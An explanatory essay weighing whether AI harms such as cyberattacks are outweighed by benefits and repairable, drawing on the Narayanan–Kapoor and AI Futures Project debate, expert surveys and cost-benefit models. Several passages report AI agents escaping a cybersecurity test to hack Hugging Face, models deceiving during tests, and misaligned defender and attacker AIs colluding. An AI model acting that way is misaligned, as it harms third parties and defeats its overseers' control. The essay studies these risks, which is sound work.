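# Whether the harms of unsafe AI, such as cyberattacks and market manipulation, are outweighed by its benefits and can be repaired by people

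## What is being claimed, and what "recoverable" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human judgement, such as translating a letter or spotting a forged payment. Criminals use the same abilities to write malware and to imitate a relative's voice on the phone, and a dishonest trader could use them to move prices with false news or sham orders. AI also causes harm that nobody intends, when it makes an error or acts on a goal its developers never meant to give it.

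Few people in the debate over AI safety deny that harms such as cyberattacks and market manipulation happen; the dispute is over how much they matter. Many people think AI will do more good than damage and that people can repair the damage, much as they did with earlier technologies. Critics answer that this holds only while AI systems stay below some level of ability, and that the newest systems are getting close to it.

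The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, computer code and images, after which they can hold a conversation, write working software and find security flaws in other people's software. An AI agent is a system, usually with such a model inside it, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, sometimes for hours, with nobody approving the individual steps. This matters for repair because an agent with the right passwords can delete files or place orders itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it. Repair also depends on where the model runs. A company can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own computers, but nobody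 can recall an open-weight model, because the developer has published its parameters and anybody can run it on their own machine.

### The benefit claim and the repair claim

The view that the harms are tolerable combines two claims. The benefit claim is that the benefits of AI exceed its harms. The repair claim is that people can repair those harms.

The claim that AI's benefits outweigh its harms is easily confused with the claim that people can repair those harms. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects arguments from people who doubt that AI is dangerous, in order to rebut them. It quotes a remark from a 2019 conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could kill everyone, and that people will presumably learn from the smaller failures. The paper summarizes this as a claim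 that the pros of AI will outweigh the cons, but the quoted remark is about learning from failure and doesn't weigh pros against cons.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. The benefits of a drug that saves ten thousand lives and kills ten people far outweigh its harms, but nobody can repair the ten deaths. Conversely, suppose a firm saves $1 million a year by using AI tools, and attackers use similar tools to lock the firm's files. The firm restores every file from its backups, at a cost of $3 million. It has fully repaired the damage but is still $2 million worse off that year.

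Let *B* be the benefits, *R* the cost of repair, and *L* the value of what remains lost after repair. The benefit claim is that *B* > *R* + *L*. The repair claim is that spending *R* restores essential functions within a reasonable time and, in its stronger form, that *L* is small. This claim does not involve *B*. Good repair helps the benefit claim by reducing *L*, but it adds to *R*, so anyone who treats a repaired harm as no harm at all has left *R* out of the sum.

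People also confuse repair with interception, which means stopping a dangerous system before it does its worst damage. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a popular argument about interception from newspaper pieces and interviews. According to this argument, before a superintelligent AI (one that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field) could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, perhaps give it access to weapons, and fail to shut it down. They would have an opportunity to intervene at each of these checkpoints. Even if the argument is right, it is about prevention, not repair. An operator who switches off a faulty trading program after ten minutes has intervened successfully, but the trades it made in that time still stand.

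### Recoverable, irreversible and bounded harm

A harm is *recoverable* if the affected person, firm or system can regain essential functions within a stated time and at a stated cost. It is *irreversible* if no available effort can undo it, though money or help may sometimes compensate for it. It is *bounded* if something identifiable limits how large it can get, whether or not anyone can undo it.

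A single harm can meet more than one of these definitions. Recovery means regaining functions, and irreversibility means the damage can't be undone, so a harm can be both recoverable and irreversible. A pianist who loses a toe, for example, is back at work within weeks but never gets the toe back. Whether a harm is bounded is a separate question. A faulty insulin pump may kill its wearer, which is irreversible, but it cannot kill more than one person. A malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer may do only damage that technicians can repair, yet nobody may be able to predict how far it will spread.

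The definition of "recoverable" includes a cost and a time, so a claim that a harm is recoverable is incomplete without details of who recovers (a person, a firm, a sector or a civilisation), how fast, and at what cost to whom. A hospital that gets its computers back in three days has a short disruption, while one that needs three months has to send patients elsewhere all that time, which causes further harm. Those who bear the cost are often not those best placed to prevent the harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who is most vulnerable to the risks of AI and who is responsible for dealing with them. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In other dangerous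 industries, liability law and mandatory standards help to close the gap between those who bear the harm and those who can prevent it, but Saeri and colleagues call comparable mechanisms for AI "nascent or absent".

Restoring something lost is also different from compensating somebody for its loss. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) is one of the few attempts to rank kinds of harm by how far people can reverse them, but it blurs this distinction by claiming that irreversibility removes the possibility of repair or compensation. That seems too strong, because a court can award a widow damages, which may matter a great deal to her even though they can't bring back her spouse.

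Khan and Prithula's ranking is still useful as a first guess. Of eleven categories, it lists environmental harm as the least reversible and financial or occupational harm as the most, because they reason that restitution, insurance, new employment and welfare can make up for most financial and job losses. The ranking is based on their judgement, not on measurements, and the categories are broad enough to produce odd results. For example, it treats damage to physical infrastructure as less reversible than bodily harm, even though people can rebuild a collapsed bridge but can't revive those it killed.

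How much reversibility matters morally depends on the ethical theory. It matters a lot to a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on total welfare. It counts for little in an ethics of rights, because a violation remains wrong even after someone has remedied it. So even if someone proved that people can repair the harms of unsafe AI, some who understood the proof would be unmoved.

### Four cases

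The first example is a trade that an exchange cancels because the price was plainly a mistake. The buyer gets the money back and the seller gets the shares back. This is about as close as real life comes to restoring the earlier state, and it is possible because the exchange records who traded what with whom and has the authority to reverse the trade. But the cancellation doesn't reverse the sale of any other shares the buyer sold to pay for the purchase, because those went to a third party at a proper price.

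Suppose attackers encrypt a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The hospital turns ambulances away, and a patient dies on the longer drive to another hospital. Three weeks later, technicians have restored the records from backups and the wards are running normally. The harm to the hospital was recoverable, though repairing it took three weeks and the hospital had to pay the technicians. Society at large has hardly changed. The patient's death is irreversible, though the family may receive compensation if someone can show that the delay caused the death and that somebody is liable.

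All of those descriptions are correct, so anyone who claims that a harm is recoverable has to specify the unit that recovers. The larger the unit, the easier recovery becomes. Europe's population, for example, recovered from the Black Death, though it took something like two centuries. At the scale of a civilisation, almost the only unrecoverable harm is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to restore a good future or to direct it. It is therefore true that cyberattacks are recoverable in the sense that society survives them, but this is a very low standard.

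Nobody can make readers forget a published secret or find every copy of it, but people can sometimes make the secret worthless. A firm can change its leaked passwords so that they are of no use to a thief, whereas a patient cannot change leaked psychiatric notes. A single theft from one database can therefore be recoverable for one victim and irreversible for another. The harm is bounded in that the number of people in the database limits the number of victims, but it is hard to name anything that limits what strangers may do with the notes over the following decades.

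The last case is a currency that people no longer trust. An exchange official cannot fix this by cancelling transactions, because people refuse the money when they expect others to refuse it. Germany in 1923 is an example of recovery. The government introduced a new currency, the Rentenmark, at a rate of one to a trillion old paper marks, and prices steadied soon afterwards. The country had usable money again, so it had recovered on the definition above, but the earlier distribution of wealth did not return. People with savings in paper marks had lost nearly everything, while people with debts in paper marks owed almost nothing.

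The currency case also shows that a category's ranking can be wrong for some of the harms in it. Khan and Prithula place harm to the financial system under economic and corporate harm, the second most reversible of their eleven categories. That ranking fits the cancelled trade well enough, but it is badly wrong for someone who held savings in paper marks.

### How AI experts divide

Expert opinion is easier to find on the benefit claim than on the repair claim. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. About 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks or are in balance with them, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes researchers who think the benefits and risks are balanced, so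 the share who think the benefits are greater is smaller. Cybercrime was among the three negative effects that each group chose most often.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, January 2025) reports a survey that comes closer to the repair claim but still does not quite address it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111. Roughly two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had derived the statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using a language model to identify the main objections to worrying about AI.

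The answers fell into two clusters. In the one that Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", the belief that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves went with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Two of the statements bear most directly on whether the harms are manageable:

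| Statement | Share agreeing | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The clusters are correlations between answers rather than two separate camps, and many people held views from both. For example, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

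The survey also has serious limits, several of which Field lists. It is small, nine in ten of the people contacted did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety. The averages for safety researchers are especially unreliable. Most of these researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, and their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. Field also found that respondents who knew less of the AI safety literature worried less, and proposes that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. It may, but one of the correlations behind this is only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worry could also be the cause, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

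The statement's wording matters more here than the sample. Turning an AI off stops further damage but doesn't repair the damage already done. If an attack has encrypted a hospital's files, for example, they stay encrypted. The statement is also about AIs that behave badly, but in many cyberattacks the AI does what a criminal asked it to do. And no single switch turns off every copy of an open-weight model.

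The closest newer survey is by Saeri and colleagues. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. They asked how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm of various sizes within five years, rather than repeating Field's statements. For cyberattacks and weapons that rely on AI, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was 21% if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 12% if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The experts are risk specialists rather than forecasters with a track record, and Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

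The figures also do not show whether people could repair the harm, because the scale measures only its size. It counts as catastrophic, among other things, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which an economy can earn back, or the deaths of more than a million people. Panellists who foresaw either outcome would have put their percentages in the same category, so nobody can tell from the 21% how much of the harm they had in mind was repairable.

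## The case that the harms are limited and can be repaired

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest argument that people can repair the harms. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but did so over decades, while people adapted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press, but they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. In May 2026 they defended this view against the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

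They argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, so the main defences have to lie outside the model. They add that defenders can use AI too, and that resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to take a shock, keep its essential functions and recover, limits the damage wherever an attack comes from. Restricting access to AI, in their view, makes everyone depend on one barrier. They conclude that governments should focus on hardening hospitals and power grids rather than on controlling what AI companies release.

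The 2025 essay describes what its authors see as the median outcome, and it leaves out military AI altogether.

### Defences outside the model

Phishing means sending a message that tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful link. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, an attacker uses AI to phish employees of a large company. The AI scans social media profiles, picks out employees who have posted personal details, writes each of them a convincing email, and uses the passwords it collects to log in to their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. This is true of the earlier steps, since marketing departments also study potential customers and send them persuasive emails, but few people have an innocent reason to log in with somebody else's password. The attacker's own code combines the steps into an attack, and a model that receives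 only a request for an email has no access to that code.

A developer can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, but it will then refuse many honest users or let many criminals through. Giving the model more context, such as the user's browsing history, would help it tell them apart. But it would also create a new store of personal data to steal and break the security principle of least privilege, which is to give each person or program only the access it needs.

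Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the main defences "downstream", at the points an attack must get past to cause harm. Against phishing, these are email filters, browser warnings about malicious sites, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training. Security engineers developed them over decades to stop human criminals, and they work much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous supplies.

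This premise is convincing for a model that writes one email at a time, but less so for AI agents. A criminal who gives an agent the whole job also gives it the plan, so the company running the agent has a record of the entire attack. The criminal can still split the work between several accounts or use an open-weight model, so the premise holds, but it is weaker than the example suggests. These defences also mostly prevent harm rather than repair it.

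Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would protect against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They also list ways to control such systems: audits, monitoring, fail-safes, automatic cut-offs, and software designed so that people can reverse its actions. Reversible actions matter most for repair, because an operator who notices a mistake late can still undo it.

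The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster AI progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agrees that control is valuable while AI systems are close to human ability, if only because it gives people more time. Beyond that level, it thinks the comparison with phishing fails. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password is enough unless the threat is Mossad, in which case it is useless. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that your own spam filter isn't working for the enemy, that attackers will spend only modest resources on you, and that they can't overturn the legal order that protects you. An intelligence agency can't assume these things about its opponents, so it checks the loyalty of its staff as well as the security of its computers,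 and alignment is the equivalent of that loyalty check for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to this depends on a forecast. They accept that AI will keep improving indefinitely, but deny that it will become more capable in any useful sense than people who use AI. They also think society can limit how much power any system gets. They argue that defenders will have AI to help them detect deception and can examine the inside of the system they are checking. The AI Futures Project replies that human ability is not a natural upper limit. It concedes that if AI stays roughly where Narayanan and Kapoor expect, their kind of control might work indefinitely.

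### Whether defenders can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from the history of computer security. In a 2026 essay, they recall that attackers had the advantage for a while when worms (programs that copy themselves across a network) were new. Fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. The remedy was to make software more secure, not to restrict access to computers or the internet. Software makers improved browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically, got better at issuing fixes, and offered bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws).

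Automated bug-finding tools followed a similar course. A fuzzer feeds a program vast numbers of odd or malformed inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would lead a program down each path in its code. Both have for years found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them for free. Criminals could use them too, but they became core tools of defence because defenders paid for most of the work on them and had deeper access to the systems under test. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that if society has already adapted to superhuman bug-finding once, the further abilities of language models may not call for exceptional measures.

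The inference has a gap, because an AI agent may do work that a fuzzer leaves to people. A fuzzer typically reports that some input crashes a program, and a skilled person then has to turn the crash into an attack. An AI agent may do both. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the agents discovered a previously unknown flaw and used it to get in.

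The same incident also supports the claim that AI helps defenders. Marcus reports that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the break-in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something close to this if developers made their models useless for security work. But Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff. A school would probably have had neither the agents nor anyone who knew which other model to try.

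Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organisations need years to change how they work, but they admit that an attacker can skip that process. They also say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk, and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

These concessions weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more than they acknowledge. Their original essay describes how factories needed nearly forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If hospitals adopt AI defences at a similar pace while criminals adopt AI attacks at once, the delay favours the attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose public investment in simulated attacks on schools and power grids, with AI helping to find the weak points,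 and in bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. They admit that none of this will happen automatically, and that the US government has so far done little of it.

The AI Futures Project doubts that AI adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts, which still mostly use simple, decades-old statistics to make predictions about people. The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also notes that X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler".

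These figures count users but don't measure how much they rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that although 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both sets of numbers are now old. Working hours also seem a poor guide to danger, since a person can take very bad advice in a minute. Slow adoption would help with repair by letting people learn from small failures before AI controls anything vital, but the doctors' habits suggest that institutions may not always be able to set the pace.

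The AI Futures Project has a separate objection to relying on AI for defence. If the defender's and attacker's AIs are both misaligned, they might ignore their assigned roles and make a deal with each other. The group accepts that defence might be possible if only some systems are misaligned. So the argument for defensive AI works against criminals, but it works against misaligned AI only if at least some of the defenders' systems are trustworthy.

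### Resilience and its four groups of measures

Prevention will sometimes fail, and the argument then depends on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which deal with harm that has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Liability does better, but courts may struggle to establish what caused a given harm. Resilience, as they use the term, is broader than repair because it includes preparing in advance so that shocks are less likely to cause harm and any harm they do cause is smaller.

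They sort the measures into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers, international cooperation |
| Defences that help however AI develops | Early warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
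| Measures that help if AI is a normal technology | Competition, including open releases of models; wide access to AI for defence; several regulators instead of one |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people on all sides can support them. The AI Futures Project shares several of the recommendations, including transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the fourth group, by contrast, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, because controlling one could require a small number of authorities to restrict who has powerful AI. They still cautiously recommend these measures, and say that governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect.

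A government can reverse some of these measures, for example by merging its regulators or withdrawing a subsidy. Open-weight models are the exception because nobody can add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, as Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs points out in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The time to be cautious about open releases is therefore before publication, because a promise to reconsider later is worth little.

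The AI Futures Project also questions whether spreading AI widely helps governments respond to shocks. It asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups quickly after an attack would find this easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The example is fair, but it concerns how quickly an authority can act, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with how much fails at once. They worry about a company so dominant that its AI agent controls almost every consumer device, because one error could then destroy data on a catastrophic scale. Decentralisation limits the damage from that kind of accident, even if it makes sanctions harder to enforce.

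### The case against restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models. They argue that such policies create single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on a few approved models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it, much as worms in the 2000s could spread because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. And if a country relies on keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them, one theft, leak or cheaper training method can defeat the policy, and the country will have neglected its other defences.

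Enforcement would be hard too. The 2026 essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, where nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even that was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The essay argues that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. To keep enforcing restrictions, a government would need ever more control over what people may build and publish. The essay describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

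They don't oppose every restriction. They regard US export controls on chips as modest, and say that testing a model before its release could give defenders time to prepare. They object to what they call extraordinary intervention, which they consider more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

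Thompson admires Narayanan and Kapoor's work but disagrees with them about risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he calls their original essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has read on AI, and finds that growth and employment figures fit it well. As Narayanan and Kapoor report his argument, AI is abnormal because its dangers emerge as models grow more capable, and even the developers do not know of them in advance. If nobody knows which danger will come next, past technologies are a poor guide, and a government may have to keep some products off the market. Thompson also describes the worry that AI will learn to build better AI, whereas cars never turned themselves into fighter jets.

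A writer in Prospect had raised a milder version of this objection in 2025. The writer was "deeply sympathetic" to the argument but objected that the word "normal" suggests AI behaves in understandable ways, like earlier technologies, and cited a malfunction of Grok as evidence that it doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had partly answered this point before Thompson made it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have always had unpredictable effects on society because those effects arise from how people and technology interact. AI companions, for instance, surprised most observers. But Thompson is concerned with unforeseen abilities of the models themselves, whereas a new social habit usually spreads slowly enough for people to notice it. The argument about resilience is a better reply. A hospital with tested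 backups can recover its files even if nobody had foreseen the attacker's technique. Resilience helps much less if the surprise is a new kind of target that people have not thought to protect, or a harm that backups cannot undo.

### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero, and that further research could settle this. They don't claim that people could repair an existential catastrophe.

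They compare the uncertainty about misaligned AI to the uncertainty about the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected only the astronomers' uncertainty about its path, which further measurements resolved. Nuclear war is different, they say. If an analyst puts its probability over the next decade at 10%, the figure mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation would do little to change it.

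Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the case for catastrophe rests on assumptions that may be false. In one thought experiment, a very powerful AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and seizes all the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give a system that much power without first seeing it work in less important jobs. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system could get past this safeguard by behaving well in tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help.

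The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters elsewhere gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. Learning unknown facts, such as a leader's intentions, could change those estimates sharply, just as learning facts about future AI could change estimates of misalignment. The AI Futures Project adds that erosion of social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, is speculative in the same sense.

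It also argues that ignoring speculative risks is dangerous even if the category makes sense. In early March 2020, some people discounted the threat of a COVID-19 pandemic because forecasts relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China as within it. Waiting to confirm those assumptions would have meant acting too late.

The first objection blurs the distinction but does not quite remove it, and the group itself says that nuclear war and AI differ mainly in degree. The second objection is to a recommendation that Narayanan and Kapoor never make outright. They distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, but they want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty and to prefer policies that help no matter who turns out to be right. The asteroid example is a poor match for AI. Astronomers could find the answer with telescopes, years before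 any impact, and looking did not make an impact more likely, whereas the most informative experiment with AI may be to build the system itself.

### What the authors have written since the summer of 2026

Experts drew opposite lessons from the attack on Hugging Face, which tested several of these premises. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the attack, and that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. At a conference in November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called such events a "significant loss of control" and said that they could easily happen in financial markets too, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

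Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They hold that known methods of control would have stopped the attack, which fits their original argument, but they also say control is not a solved problem. They discuss remedies including liability for AI companies and standards for how those companies govern themselves.

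If they are right about the methods, the incident is still a problem for their earlier view that market forces would be the main thing keeping AI under control. OpenAI failed to contain its agents even though it had the money, the expertise and a strong commercial reason to do so. The incident also doesn't fit the paperclip robot story, in which a faulty system fails an early test and its owners redesign it before it can do much damage. OpenAI's agents harmed another company during a test.

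In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, although he doubts that any single laboratory milestone would put everyone out of work overnight. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems capable enough to overturn the assumptions behind the case for resilience.

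## The case for weighing benefits and harms in one sum

Tested backups cost money, and holding back a useful model deprives its users of its benefits. The case for resilience doesn't settle when either is worthwhile, or what to do about harms that no backup can undo. Cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution rules, addresses both questions by converting benefits, repairs and irreversible losses into one unit, usually money.

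### How the sum works

An analyst lists what might happen under a policy, gives each outcome a probability *p* and a value *v* (negative for a loss), multiplies the two and adds up the results. The total is the policy's expected value:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

Outcomes further in the future usually count for less. The analyst divides a value that arrives in *t* years by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 7%, $100 received in ten years counts as about $51 today. The analyst repeats the calculation for the other policies, including doing nothing, and recommends the one with the highest total.

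Suppose AI brings a country benefits of 100 a year and repairable harms of 10 a year, for a net benefit of 90. If there is also a 1% chance each year of an irreversible loss of 20,000, the expected loss is 200 and the total falls to −110. The total is positive only if the yearly chance of that loss is below 0.45% (90 ÷ 20,000). Doubling the repairable harms would lower this threshold only to 0.40%, so the result depends almost entirely on the irreversible loss.

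Governments usually have to decide whether to require a particular safeguard, and seldom whether AI is good on balance. A safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the loss multiplied by the reduction in the loss's probability. If the yearly probability of the loss is 0.3%, AI is good on balance, with a total of 30. A safeguard that costs 5 and lowers the probability to 0.2% is still well worth having, because it prevents an expected loss of 20. If the probability is 1%, AI is bad on balance, but a safeguard that costs 5 and lowers the probability by only 0.01 percentage points isn't worth having, because it prevents an expected loss of just 2. The AI researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues that the benefits at least match the risks could therefore support very strict safeguards without contradicting themselves.

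### What people have measured on the benefit side

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss much of their value. Economists instead estimate consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, ran online choice experiments to find out how much money US adults would want in return for giving up AI chatbots for a month:

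| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is roughly the average times the number of users times twelve months. Using the same method, Collis estimated the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, about fourteen times what the companies earned from these tools in the United States.

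The average is far above the median because a minority of users value chatbots very highly. In the demand curve that Collis shows, about 44% of users would give up AI for a month for $1, while 12% would keep it even if offered $400. The total depends heavily on that 12%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's later update, *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, and that the surplus grew only because more people used the tools.

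These benefits are large, but the harms haven't been subtracted from them. The method counts what a chatbot is worth to its user and leaves out its effects on anyone else, so a fraudster who would want $1,000 to give it up raises the total. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would have paid to get it.

Benefits at work are harder to add to the sum. Fruits and Stout (2026) note in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that people in the US adopted generative AI faster than they had personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage, but adoption measures use rather than output. Randomized trials come closer to measuring output. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee, in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, that researchers have now studied generative AI in customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing and education.

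A trial can show that AI helps a worker finish a task sooner, but the employer gains only if the saved time is put to use. A programmer who writes twice as much code may just create a longer queue for the colleague who reviews it. Similarly, an AI that finds a security flaw helps defenders only once somebody has fixed it, and until then the discovery may help attackers more.

Most of the benefit in the economists' models comes from economic growth several times faster than today's and much longer lives, neither of which has happened yet.

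### How much risk growth could justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In the simpler of two models that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, describes, AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year, against about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of running it also brings a probability *δ* of human extinction. Society should stop when consumption reaches the level *c*\* at which

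*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and get less out of each extra purchase.

How fast welfare rises with consumption depends on a number called *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, without limit. If *γ* is 2, welfare approaches a fixed ceiling, however much consumption grows.

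If the yearly risk is 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10 and society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. With *γ* = 1, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction has reached one in three. With *γ* = 2, and counting today's consumption as 1, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has grown by just 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them to show how sharply the answer changes with the risk.

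The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single one, which society takes at the moment it adopts the AI, and allows AI to lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
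|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
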